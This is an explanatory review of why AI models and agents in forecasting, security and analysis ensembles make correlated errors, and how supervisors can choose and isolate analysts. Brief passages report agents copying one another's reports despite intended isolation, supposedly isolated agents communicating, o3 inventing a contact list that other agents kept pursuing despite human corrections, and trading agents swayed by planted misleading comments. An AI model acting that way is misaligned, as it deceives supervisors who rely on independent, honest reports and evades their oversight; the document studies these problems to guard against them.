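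Dar also scored how similarly the agents investigated, with 1 meaning an identical mix of actions. Two different models working on the same finding scored 0.58 on average, while the same model working on two different findings scored 0.29. Pairs that reached opposite verdicts had investigated almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one judged the code vulnerable and the other called the finding a false alarm. With the same task and tools, changing the model had little effect on which evidence an agent examined. Dar works for Rival, which makes the tool, and helped create the benchmark, so an outside replication would be useful.

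A study of trading, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), also found a link between capability and similarity. The researchers gave seven models (the paper lists eight) 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The models decided how to trade but did not value the stock themselves. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained, and correlated what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models.

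The more capable a pair of models was on average, the more their remaining behaviour correlated. Capability and shared developer together explained 47% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Having the same developer had no significant effect. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance of the remaining behaviour below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

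The remainder may reflect sensible behavior as well as error, because two models that both respond sensibly to a price trend or an analyst's view will correlate. Weak models may also act more randomly, which would lower their correlation with every other model and make capability look important. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. The trading study is good evidence that capable models behave alike, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes.

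### Where shared errors could come from

Training text is the most obvious possible cause of the shared mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a false claim that is common there can reach all the models. Spiro found some support for this. Across five subject categories, the models' average biases closely followed those of human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the models and the forecasters both overestimated the probability of yes by 25 percentage points. Models that had learned from the same news and commentary as the forecasters would show this pattern. But five categories are very few, and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on different text, and none of these studies did that.

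Ross and colleagues mention a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. If this is right, even models trained on different text might become more alike as they improve. Other researchers have recently challenged the hypothesis, and Ross and colleagues did not test it.

There is better evidence that models make the same mistakes because they share a base model. Developers often build new models by further training an existing one, and the new model can keep the old one's mistakes. Among models on Hugging Face, agreement on wrong answers was about 8 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture, with developer and accuracy held constant. This result comes from comparing existing models, not from an experiment, but the mechanism is clear in some cases. Meta's Llama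 3.2 90B, which handles images, builds on an earlier language model closely related to Llama 3.1 70B. The 90B and 70B models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the Helm questions they both missed.

Mistakes could also pass between companies when one trains its model on text written by another's model. None of these studies tested whether this happens. Such training might explain the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models, but an undisclosed common base model would explain them just as well.

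After the initial training, developers adjust their models to give answers that people rate highly. Spiro suggests that this post-training could push models towards the same habits, such as the same way of expressing uncertainty, and so do Ross and colleagues. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a single model's output is less varied after it has learned from human ratings. This supports the suggestion only indirectly, because a model can repeat itself without resembling any other model. None of these researchers compared the errors of different models before and after post-training.

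Finally, agents that search for evidence may find the same sources. Ross and colleagues came closest to testing this, in a simulated market where the agents saw an accurate or nearly accurate signal of a stock's value. In one condition, every agent also received eight comments per round claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. The share of the agents' trades that pushed the price towards its true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the misleading ones. When agents given the misleading comments made up the whole market, the price strayed from the true value five to seven times as far as it did with traders who bought and sold at random.

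The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so they were closer to instructions than to a flawed article found in a search. Ross and colleagues also had no comparison group in which each agent received different misinformation. The experiment shows that one bad source can mislead a whole group of agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary research. The models in Kim's and Spiro's tests shared errors while working only from the text of the questions, so shared errors don't require shared sources.

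### Hard questions and tempting answers

Models can make the same mistakes without a common origin, which is the main objection to reading these results as signs of one. Some questions are hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. Others have a wrong answer so plausible that most models that get the question wrong will choose it.

Kim and colleagues deal with the first possibility by counting only questions that both models got wrong, but they do not rule out the second. If one of the three wrong options on each Helm question received three quarters of all wrong answers, two unrelated models would match on 59% of the questions they both missed, almost exactly the observed 60%. They acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, so more accurate models may be more likely to choose them. They note that the measure used by Goel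 and colleagues has the same limitation.

The objection applies most strongly to the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. An accurate model can rule out the implausible options, so when it errs it tends to pick a plausible wrong answer, and other accurate models tend to pick the same one. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The effects of developer and architecture are harder to explain this way. Every pair of models answered the same questions, and the regression controlled for accuracy, yet models with the same developer or architecture still made the same mistakes more often.

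The security findings allow an estimate of how much difficulty contributes to shared errors. Dar grouped the runs by the subject of the code and found that accuracy ranged from 24% to 88%, excluding the doubtful repository. Suppose the four agents were equally accurate within each subject and erred independently. All four would then be wrong on about 4% of findings if every subject were equally hard, and on about 10% given the measured differences between subjects. The actual figure was 16%, so these differences account for roughly half of the excess over 4%. The estimate is crude because the subjects come from the agents' own verdicts.

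Difficulty alone does not explain even that half. On a yes-or-no question, an agent guessing at random would be right half of the time. An accuracy of 24% means that something led the agents towards the wrong answer, unless the labels are wrong. The code may have looked dangerous enough to fool most human reviewers too, or the models may all have learned to treat a certain pattern as a vulnerability regardless of the code around it. Dar's data cannot show which explanation is right.

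The other studies control for less. Spiro checked for leaked answers but did not adjust for the difficulty of the questions, and the shared outcome inflates the correlation. Ross and colleagues removed each model's response to the price gap but not its responses to the other features of a scenario. Researchers could give the same questions to people and see which wrong answers they choose. If people chose the same ones as often as the models do, the questions would be the more likely cause, though people and models could still have picked up the same false belief from the same writing.

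For someone who only uses an ensemble's reports, the cause of the correlation between the models' errors matters less than its size. Suppose all three models in the invented hospital case put the probability of a closure too high. They may have learned from news coverage to overestimate how often hospitals hit by ransomware close, because those that stay open rarely make the news. Or the evidence may be so thin that any careful reader would reach the same wrong figure. Either way, the average is just as wrong and the agreement between the models is just as misleading.

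The person designing the ensemble needs to know why the models share an error, because the remedies differ. If the models inherited the error from a common source, replacing one model with an analyst of a different background, perhaps a human, could expose it. If the available evidence misleads everyone who reads it, another analyst will make the same mistake, and the money is better spent on new evidence, such as a test of how long the hospitals' own backups take to restore.

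## Choosing the analysts

The designer of an ensemble can run one model several times, add other models, give the agents different roles or different evidence, or add a method that is not a language model. Each change reduces only the errors that come from what it changes. A second run of the same model may find different sources in its searches, but it has the same biases when judging them. A second model can still repeat a mistake in an incident report that both models read.

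### Repeating one model

The easiest way to add an analyst is to run the same model again, which averages out luck. FutureSearch, whose own app often runs several agents on a question, gives an example in its blog post *Run agents twice for fun and profit*. On October 15, two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the chance that Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would approve a long-stalled environmental bill by the end of the year. The first run spent all 17 of its searches on bill numbers and procedure, and forecast 30%. The second happened to search more broadly and found that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate conference, which gave politicians a reason to act. It forecast 35%, and the bill passed two weeks later.

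The average of the two forecasts, 32.5%, is hardly better than the first. A supervisor who read both reports would have learned that one run had missed the conference, which is more useful than the average. FutureSearch therefore recommends that a person or an agent review the two results for anything important that only one of them found.

Repeated runs help much less when the agents do not search. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to questions such as how much coffee a conference drinks. A model's average error on a question, which all its runs share, accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in its errors. Averaging thirty runs therefore reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. By the formula for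 the effective number of analysts, thirty runs were equivalent to 1.10 independent runs.

By the same formula, if the errors of any two runs have correlation ρ, adding one run to n runs lowers the variance of their average by σ²(1−ρ)/(n(n+1)). At ρ = 0.9, the second run removes 5% of a single run's variance, the third 1.7% and the fourth 0.8%.

Extra runs of the strongest models may be the most redundant. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models infer what their teammates are thinking in the card game Hanabi. Copies of the same model failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, mostly because some teammates were harder to read than others. After adjusting for that difficulty and for each model's accuracy, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected, while copies of Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini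 did not fail together more often than expected.

Some designers try to make runs differ by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random but gives it no new information. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-run average changed by only about 1%.

At FutureSearch, a run costs about $0.55 per question. If the invented hospital assessment needed 40 separate estimates, six runs of each would cost about $130. With only one run per model, the supervisor cannot tell whether two reports differ because of the models or by chance, so running each model twice is worth this cost even when it barely improves the average.

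### Adding other models

FutureSearch also scored its agents on 1,367 forecasting questions with the Brier score, where lower is better. Two runs of Opus 4.6 each scored 0.130. Averaging the forecasts from those two runs and one run each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave a score of 0.125.

This design does not separate repetition from model diversity, because the average of four contains both and FutureSearch gives no score for the two Opus runs averaged alone. If two forecasters have the same Brier score B, their average scores exactly

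B − d²/4,

where d² is the mean squared difference between their forecasts. If the two Opus runs typically differed by 10 percentage points, their average would have scored 0.1275, and half of the improvement would have come without a second model. FutureSearch could settle the matter with forecasts it already has, by comparing the average of the two Opus runs with the average of one Opus run and one run of another model.

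Fortuna and Bertalanič separated the effect of mixing models from the effect of adding runs by comparing groups of the same size. Five runs of one model had an error 0.035 orders of magnitude lower than a single run. Groups of five that mixed models had an error a further 0.139 lower than the average for five-run groups of their member models, about four times the gain from repeating one model. Among five models of similar accuracy, mixing reduced the error by 6.6%.

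However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than five runs of the single most accurate model. That model's lead over the others was larger than the benefit of diversity. All the models were fairly small and ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the result may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which could be closer to one another in accuracy. Still, it shows that an organisation with access to one clearly superior model can lose accuracy by weighting weaker models equally with it.

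When the candidates are equally accurate, the first few additions matter most. At an error correlation of 0.5, near the low end of the range estimated earlier for three forecasting models, adding a second model removes 25% of a single model's variance, a third removes another 8% and a fourth another 4%. The developer's name is a poor guide to which models to add, since the Google and Writer models made nearly identical errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič also could not distinguish correlations within model families from those between families. The supervisor therefore needs to compare the candidates' errors on reference questions.

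Adding new models does not correct factual errors that all the models learned from the same public text. New models also have drawbacks besides the price of running them. In the invented hospital case, every additional vendor would receive confidential details of the network, and somebody would have to test the instructions again for each model.

### Roles and personas

A persona is an identity given to an agent in its instructions, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Writing one takes only a few lines of text, which makes it a tempting substitute for a second model.

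In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) directly tested whether personas lower error correlation. They had agents diagnose medical cases while posing as different specialists, and correlated the errors of pairs of agents running on the same model at the same temperature.

| Error correlation | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 |
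| Gemma-4 MoE | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Both differences are in the hoped-for direction, but the 95% intervals overlap and each figure rests on only 7 to 18 pairs. Even if the estimates are accurate, the benefit is tiny. Using the Qwen figures, five agents with different personas would count as 1.39 analysts, compared with 1.33 for five agents with the same persona.

Other tests show correlated errors across roles but lack a comparison group. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three GPT-5.5 agents acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Their errors correlated strongly, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. Ji then rewrote the roles in several ways, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version. Ji did not test a panel of three identical agents, so we can't tell how much the roles lowered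 the correlation. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), majority votes across personas were 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points more accurate than the average persona, but voting across repeated runs of one persona might have produced some or all of this gain.

A role can also introduce its own bias. One of Ji's rewritten skeptics raised accuracy by 5.8 points, and by 5.0 when he repeated the comparison, though the first gain was not significant after correction for the seven alternatives he had tried. Ji attributes most of the panel's effect to a change in how readily it accepted claims, because the agents had no new evidence. A hospital that asks an agent to think like an attacker may likewise get a higher estimate simply because of the role.

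Telling agents how to work may help more than giving them personas. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave five agents on different models each a different template for breaking a problem into parts. The group's error fell by 4.6%, and the part of the error that repeated runs share also shrank. The improvement was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the six prompt changes they had tested, so the result is worth following up but doesn't yet justify relying on templates.

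### A simulated Delphi panel

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used a panel made up entirely of personas. Five agents running on the same model pose as experts, such as a threat intelligence analyst and a malware reverse engineer. They follow the Delphi method, with a mediator agent summarising their answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates against three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at security tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates with descriptions of the agents and tasks, and asked for the missing number. For panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the mean of the other agents' rates was off by 12 to 20 points.

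These results validate a rather narrow skill, placing a named AI system among others whose scores are known. When the names of the agents and benchmarks were hidden, the correlation on two benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero. On the third, part of the correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 came from the difference between easy and hard types of task, since each type's average alone gave a correlation of 0.79. The test included nothing like estimating how often criminals close a hospital, for which no table of neighbouring values exists. It also used a single round of estimates, so it did not test the mediator's feedback. Lorenz and Fritz describe these checks as necessary conditions that cannot deliver final proof.

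The correlations also don't show that the personas contributed anything. In a different task, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five experts with five copies of a generic skilled forecaster, and the panels' estimates moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points. They also compared first-round answers to the ransomware questions that Barrett, Murray and colleagues had put to human experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The answers differed by 2.4 points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's feedback, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. These are differences between answers, not between errors, but they suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of persona.

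One mistake persisted despite the personas and the change of model. For a question about ransom payments, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average amount they pay, $550,000. The question was meant to cover only the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. An unclear question misleads the whole ensemble, so the error can be removed only by rewording the question.

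### Listing scenarios

Repeated runs help more when analysts list scenarios than when they estimate probabilities, because one analyst is enough to put a scenario on the list. If each run independently has probability q of including a given scenario, the probability that at least one of n runs includes it is 1 − (1−q)ⁿ. A scenario that a single run includes 5% of the time has a 79% chance of appearing in thirty runs. If the model never produces the scenario, q is zero and more runs don't help.

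Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026). They used the Futures Wheel, a planning exercise that starts from an event and repeatedly asks what would happen next. Simulated participants completed the exercise thirty times for each of four technologies: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" (a chatbot connected with mourning) and a hypothetical app for arranging one's own death. The runs produced 86 to 110 consequences per technology, which the researchers condensed to 27 to 47 distinct risks, roughly one per run.

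For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same exercise, and some of them could ask an AI for suggestions. They named 13 to 33 risks per technology. The experts' risks were usually less systemic (less likely to spread through society), but other experts judged them more probable. Laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns.

The comparison favours the agents because they had many attempts, thirty runs in all, and the researchers filtered their output for systemic risks before anyone rated it. A longer list is also not necessarily better, since nobody knows which of the risks will materialise. The human contribution was still valuable, as seven senior specialists who reviewed 85 of the agents' risks for the three less mature technologies added 19 new ones. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should broaden the search and people should judge the results.

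Personas may also be more useful for making lists than for estimating probabilities. On 570 medical cases, a single Qwen agent named 53.1% of the diagnoses on the doctors' reference lists, while Coburn and colleagues' panel of five specialists named 60.7%. A vote over 35 samples from the same model, which used about as much computation as the panel, named 53.7%. But the specialists could discuss the cases and add to one another's lists, whereas a majority vote tends to discard diagnoses that appear in only a few samples. A fairer test would compare the pooled diagnoses from all 35 samples with those pooled from different personas before any discussion.

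### Varying the evidence

Analysts who read the same file cannot notice what is missing from it. Ji notes that the members of his panel could point out details in the shared text but could not supply another source. Letting agents search for themselves may not solve this, since the four models in Dar's security test investigated the same finding in similar ways. The supervisor may have to give each agent different evidence.

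A simple calculation shows how this compares with adding models. Suppose that an analyst's error variance is 1, of which 0.4 comes from the model, 0.4 from the evidence file and 0.2 from luck, and that these parts are independent. With m models, k files and n analysts in a balanced design, the variance of the average is

0.4/m + 0.4/k + 0.2/n.

| Four analysts | Error variance of their average |
|---|---|
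| One model, one file | 0.85 |
| Four models, one file | 0.55 |
| One model, four files | 0.55 |
| Two models, each with both of two files | 0.45 |
| Four models, each with its own file | 0.25 |

Giving every model its own file is the most accurate design here, but if one report differs from the rest, the supervisor cannot tell whether the model or the file is the cause. Having two models each read both files gives a less accurate average, but it lets the supervisor see whether the estimates vary by model or by file.

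Dividing the evidence also gives each analyst less information. If this doubled the evidence part of the variance to 0.8, four models with separate files (0.35) would still do better than four models sharing one file (0.55). One model with four files would do worse than either (0.65). A sensible compromise is to give all the analysts the essential facts and vary the rest. In the invented hospital case, every analyst would receive the question and a description of the network. One would also get national incident statistics, another the results of the hospitals' own backup tests, and a third an insurer's claims records.

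None of the studies above compared agents that shared evidence to agents that did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. There is good evidence that new information changes estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 expert study of melting ice sheets and added later measurements to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%.

### Methods that are not language models

A base rate or a fault tree does not share the tendencies of language models, unless a language model supplies its inputs. A base rate is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. If 100 comparable hospital groups had three such closures among them in a year, the base rate would be 3%. With so few events, though, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 8.8%. Somebody also has to decide which groups are comparable.

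A fault tree works backwards from a harmful event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In the invented hospital case, attackers must enter the network (30% in a year) and then encrypt the critical systems (40%). The emergency departments close if the attackers also destroy the backups (25%) or if the backups survive but take more than 48 hours to restore (30%). The probability of this last stage is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30, or 47.5%, and the whole tree gives 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.475, or 5.7%. The tree does the same arithmetic every time and shows which number matters most, but it leaves out any route its builder did not think of. It also takes specialists' time to build and maintain.

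The source of the numbers matters more than how they are multiplied. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in a problem and had a program multiply them. The groups' errors grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Accurate multiplication did not help because the models had chosen the wrong factors. A fault tree whose probabilities all come from one language model has the same weakness, even if it looks rigorous.

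*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a design that mixes both kinds of method. Its 44 agents decide how a large investor should divide its money among 18 types of asset. Some forecast returns, 21 build portfolios by different methods, and a final agent combines the portfolios. Ang and colleagues name correlated model errors as the risk most likely to concern a chief investment officer, because these errors could turn 21 apparently different methods into "a single hidden bet". They propose using several language models alongside conventional optimisation programs, whose calculations do not depend on a language model. They also suggest rerunning the system with a different model family for each category of method.

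The paper presents one illustrative run, from March 2026, which does not test these remedies. It also argues that the risk lies in the agents' judgments rather than the whole system, because the portfolio programs are conventional. But language models choose the return forecasts that many of those programs use. In the March run, an agent lowered the expected return on US growth stocks from 8.2% to 6.2%. If that was a mistake, it affected every method that uses expected returns, but not those that use only measures of risk.

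### When a weaker analyst helps

A less accurate analyst can improve an average if its errors differ enough from those of the others. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a Brier score of B₁ and the weaker one B₂, and the supervisor gives the weaker forecast a weight of w. The combined score is

B₁ + w(B₂ − B₁) − w(1−w)d²,

where d² is again the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Some positive weight improves on the better forecaster only if d² is larger than the gap B₂ − B₁. Equal weights improve on it only if d² is more than twice the gap.

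This condition distinguishes useful differences between forecasters from noise. If the weaker forecaster copies the better one and adds random noise, the noise increases d² and the gap by the same amount, so the condition fails and any weight on the copy makes the combination worse. A useful analyst differs from the better one by more than its lower accuracy alone would explain, because it is sometimes right where the better one is wrong.

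Alur and colleagues found a case where differences between forecasters were useful. On a set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, their AI system scored 0.1258 and the market scored 0.1106, but a combination of the two beat both. If the combination was a weighted average, the system's forecasts must typically have differed from the market's by more than 12 percentage points.

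A base rate is often less accurate than a model's forecasts. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge early-stage research ideas, a base rate scored 0.240 when predicting the results of planned experiments, while the average forecast of six models scored 0.179 (lower is better). If a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies, the base rate adds nothing, because its distance from the model's forecasts equals the gap between their scores. The base rate helps when the model is overconfident or leans in one direction, as the three forecasting models in Spiro's test leaned towards yes.

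Choosing analysts for low correlation alone is a mistake, since even an agent that answers at random has errors that correlate weakly with everyone else's. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures of five models, the group's accuracy followed its members' accuracy very closely (a correlation of 0.98) but had little relation to the correlation between their errors (−0.10). This contrast is partly due to the large differences in accuracy among their models.

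An agent designed to disagree has a similar flaw. One of Ang and colleagues' agents builds the portfolio furthest from the average of the other twenty, subject to a minimum ratio of return to risk. Eighteen agents ranked that portfolio last, and the final agent gave it a weight of 2.7%. The dissenting agent may draw attention to neglected options, but it uses the same forecasts as the others, so it has no independent information about whether those forecasts are right.

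In the invented hospital case, suppose three models each have a typical error of 1 in log-odds, correlated at 0.77, and the supervisor takes a plain average. Adding a fourth model of the same kind would lower the variance of the average by 2%. Adding instead a base rate with a typical error of 1.5, correlated at only 0.2 with each model's error, would lower it by 14%. The base rate would make the average worse only if its typical error exceeded 1.9. For a fourth model correlated at 0.77 with the others, the limit is 1.05, so it has to be almost as accurate as they are to improve the average.

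## Keeping the analysts separate

Different models and different evidence improve an average only if each analyst forms its estimate before seeing the others'. Suppose that in the invented hospital case, the first finished report reaches the other five runs, and each moves its own estimate halfway towards it in log-odds. The first report then carries seven twelfths of the weight in the plain average, and each of the others carries one twelfth. If the six runs had uncorrelated errors before the copying, their average would now be only about as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent reports. The supervisor would still receive six reports, which would look more convincing because their estimates were closer together.

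### How one analyst's view reaches another

Agents can influence one another without exchanging a single message. The table lists the main routes, with invented examples from the hospital case.

| Route | Invented example | Measure that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | One analyst asks another about the backups and receives a probability with the answer | No channel between analysts; all questions go to the supervisor |
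| Shared files | An analyst looking for a network diagram finds another's finished report | A separate workspace for each run, with read-only evidence |
| Stored memory | The second run of Model A opens notes that the first run saved | Empty memory at the start of every run |
| A common draft | The first analyst writes 4% in a joint document and the others edit around it | A complete report from each analyst before anyone merges them |
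| Leading instructions | The supervisor mentions that last year's estimate was 5% | One neutral brief for everyone, with no expected answer |

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) wanted 150 AI agents to analyse the same stock-market data independently. In trial runs, however, the agents could reach one another's reports through the file system, and Gao and Xiao saw them looking at these reports. In a later account, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), they write that agents located and copied one another's output. Neither paper gives the number of agents involved or the effect on their results. For the main experiment, Gao and Xiao put each agent in a container, a closed-off computing environment with its own files.

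A file can also spread a false belief that nobody checks, even among models from different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. It took place in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty, suitably named file, and every agent that later found it treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

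Leading instructions are harder to notice than a stray file, because they reach every analyst in the same form. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents measured change over time by fitting a straight line to the data. In an earlier study with 164 human teams, 58% used relative changes from one period to the next, a method none of the agents tried. The comparison is rough, because the human teams worked on mostly different questions. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions were partly responsible, since they had asked for an average change per year and given a steady annual decline as an example. Instructions that hint at a method or an answer can push a whole ensemble in one direction even if no analyst sees another's work.

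### A procedure for separation

The supervisor starts by creating a separate workspace for each run. Each workspace contains the brief and a read-only copy of the evidence, starts with an empty memory, and has no access to the others. Each run also needs its own login and identifier. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish individual agents and not just models, because otherwise nobody can tell from the logs which of two runs of the same model opened a file.

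Every run then receives the same brief. It defines the event, the period and the form of the answer, and leaves out earlier estimates, the supervisor's opinion and other analysts' findings. Precise definitions matter. When Gao and Xiao defined the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) and asked whether it had changed, all 150 agents found it had fallen. When they asked only whether "daily trading volume" had changed, 90 agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5%. The price of the fund they were studying had roughly doubled, so both groups could be right.

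If the supervisor gives analysts different evidence, the brief should stay the same, and the supervisor should record which analyst received which file. When an analyst asks for clarification, the supervisor should send all the analysts the same written answer. Knight and Leveson took a similar precaution with their programmers, who had to ask questions by email. The answer should not reveal which analyst asked or that analyst's reasoning.

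Each analyst submits a complete report with its estimate, range, scenarios and reasons. The supervisor stores a locked copy and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Nobody, including an AI supervisor, opens a report until all of them are in, because a supervisor that has read one may pass on its contents in a follow-up question to another analyst. If a run crashes, the supervisor restarts it with the original brief. Rerunning an analyst because its answer looks odd would be a mistake, because that selects for agreement.

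The supervisor should also decide how to compare the reports before opening them. A supervisor who chooses the rules after seeing the estimates can always find a reason to discount the one that does not fit. Gao and Xiao built this safeguard into a later system that tests whether published findings hold under other reasonable methods of analysis. One agent lists the possible methods, and another decides which are valid and which statistical test will count. A third agent calculates results only after those decisions are made.

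Finally, the supervisor checks the logs for contact before comparing the reports. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. The logs should therefore record which files, memories and web pages each run opened and every message it sent. The supervisor can also test the separation by putting a harmless invented reference number in one analyst's workspace and searching the other reports for it. Citing the same public article is not evidence of contact, but the supervisor should suspect a leak if two reports contain the same invented figure and no common source explains it. If an analyst has seen another's report, the supervisor should repeat its run from the start or, if that is impossible, leave it out of the count of separate analysts.

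### Errors that isolation leaves in place

Isolating the analysts stops errors from spreading between them, but it cannot remove errors they already had. Models that learned the same false claim in training will repeat it even when they work separately.

The 150 agents show how alike isolated analysts can be. Fifty ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other hundred on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One question was whether the market had become more efficient, and economists can measure efficiency in several ways. All fifty Opus agents chose the variance ratio, while 87 of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation. The agents could not consult one another, so the agreement must have come from the models, instructions or data they shared.

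Gao and Xiao later gave the same task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares. A supervisor who had used only these agents would have seen almost all of them report that volume fell. But 80% of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars and found that it rose. Neither choice is a mistake, so this is evidence of shared habits rather than shared errors. However, agents that shared a bad habit would agree just as closely, and a supervisor who searched their logs would find nothing wrong.

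### What the agents did with one another's reports

After the isolated stage, Gao and Xiao let information pass between the agents in two steps. First, two AI reviewers, one running on Sonnet and one on Opus, wrote reviews of each agent's report, and the agent could revise its work. Then each agent read the five highest-rated reports, without their authors' names, and could revise again. The experiment cost $1,558. *When AI Analysts Disagree* uses this experiment as its pilot study, with the same agents, data and cost, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

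The table shows the interquartile range of the estimates at each stage, which is the width of the band containing the middle half of them. The estimates are yearly percentage changes.

| Question | Working alone | After written reviews | After the top five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread (dealers' gross profit) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
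| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The written reviews hardly changed the spread of estimates on any question. The agents responded to the reviews, and 42% changed what they measured. But different agents received different comments, and the resulting changes moved estimates away from the middle of the group about as often as towards it.

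The agents converged only after reading the top reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. Their best evidence comes from the question on trading volume. Two of the top reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades, so the agents had no clear reason to change. Yet 136 of the 150 agents switched measures. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 moved to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares moved to dollars. If the agents had been weighing the merits of the measures, most of the switches would probably have been in the same direction. On price impact, four of the five top reports used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%.

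The 80–99% fall in spread that Gao and Xiao report applies only to groups of estimates that converged. Across the six questions, the overall spread fell on three, stayed the same on one and rose on two. On market efficiency it rose because many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but calculated it in different ways, so imitation does not always produce agreement. The experiment also does not show whether the revised answers were better or worse, since most of the questions have no single correct answer. Some of the switches on price impact may have been sensible. But the supervisor cannot treat 99% agreement after such an exchange as if 99% of the agents had reached the same conclusion independently.

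### The case for letting analysts talk

The best argument for discussion is that one analyst may notice a mistake the others can recognise once someone points it out. *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five instances of GPT-4 on 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam. When the five disagreed, another instance summarised their reasoning, wrote a question about the disputed point and asked them all to answer again, repeating this until they agreed.

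The first-round majority was right on 91.7% of the questions, and the final consensus on 94.7%. Of the 19 discussions that began with a wrong majority, ten (53%) ended with the right answer. The council abandoned a correct majority only once or twice. Shaikh and colleagues give one case in their text and two in their table, but only the count of two fits the odds ratio of 5 that they report. On the ten questions where all five instances began with wrong answers, the council never found the right one. All five had chosen the same wrong answer on seven of these.

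These results do not prove that the exchange itself corrected the mistakes, because no comparison group of instances answered again without seeing one another's reasoning. GPT-4 usually got these questions right, so a second attempt alone might have corrected some of the errors. The exam questions also have one right answer, which a good argument can often demonstrate. The probability of a hospital closure can't be demonstrated that way, so one analyst's persuasive but mistaken argument could mislead the others.

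Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that when AI agents debate and then vote, most of the gain in performance comes from the voting. In their theoretical model, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round of debate to the next, because other agents' influences towards and away from the truth cancel on average. They report that experiments support this pattern, but they also consider a more general model in which these influences may not cancel.

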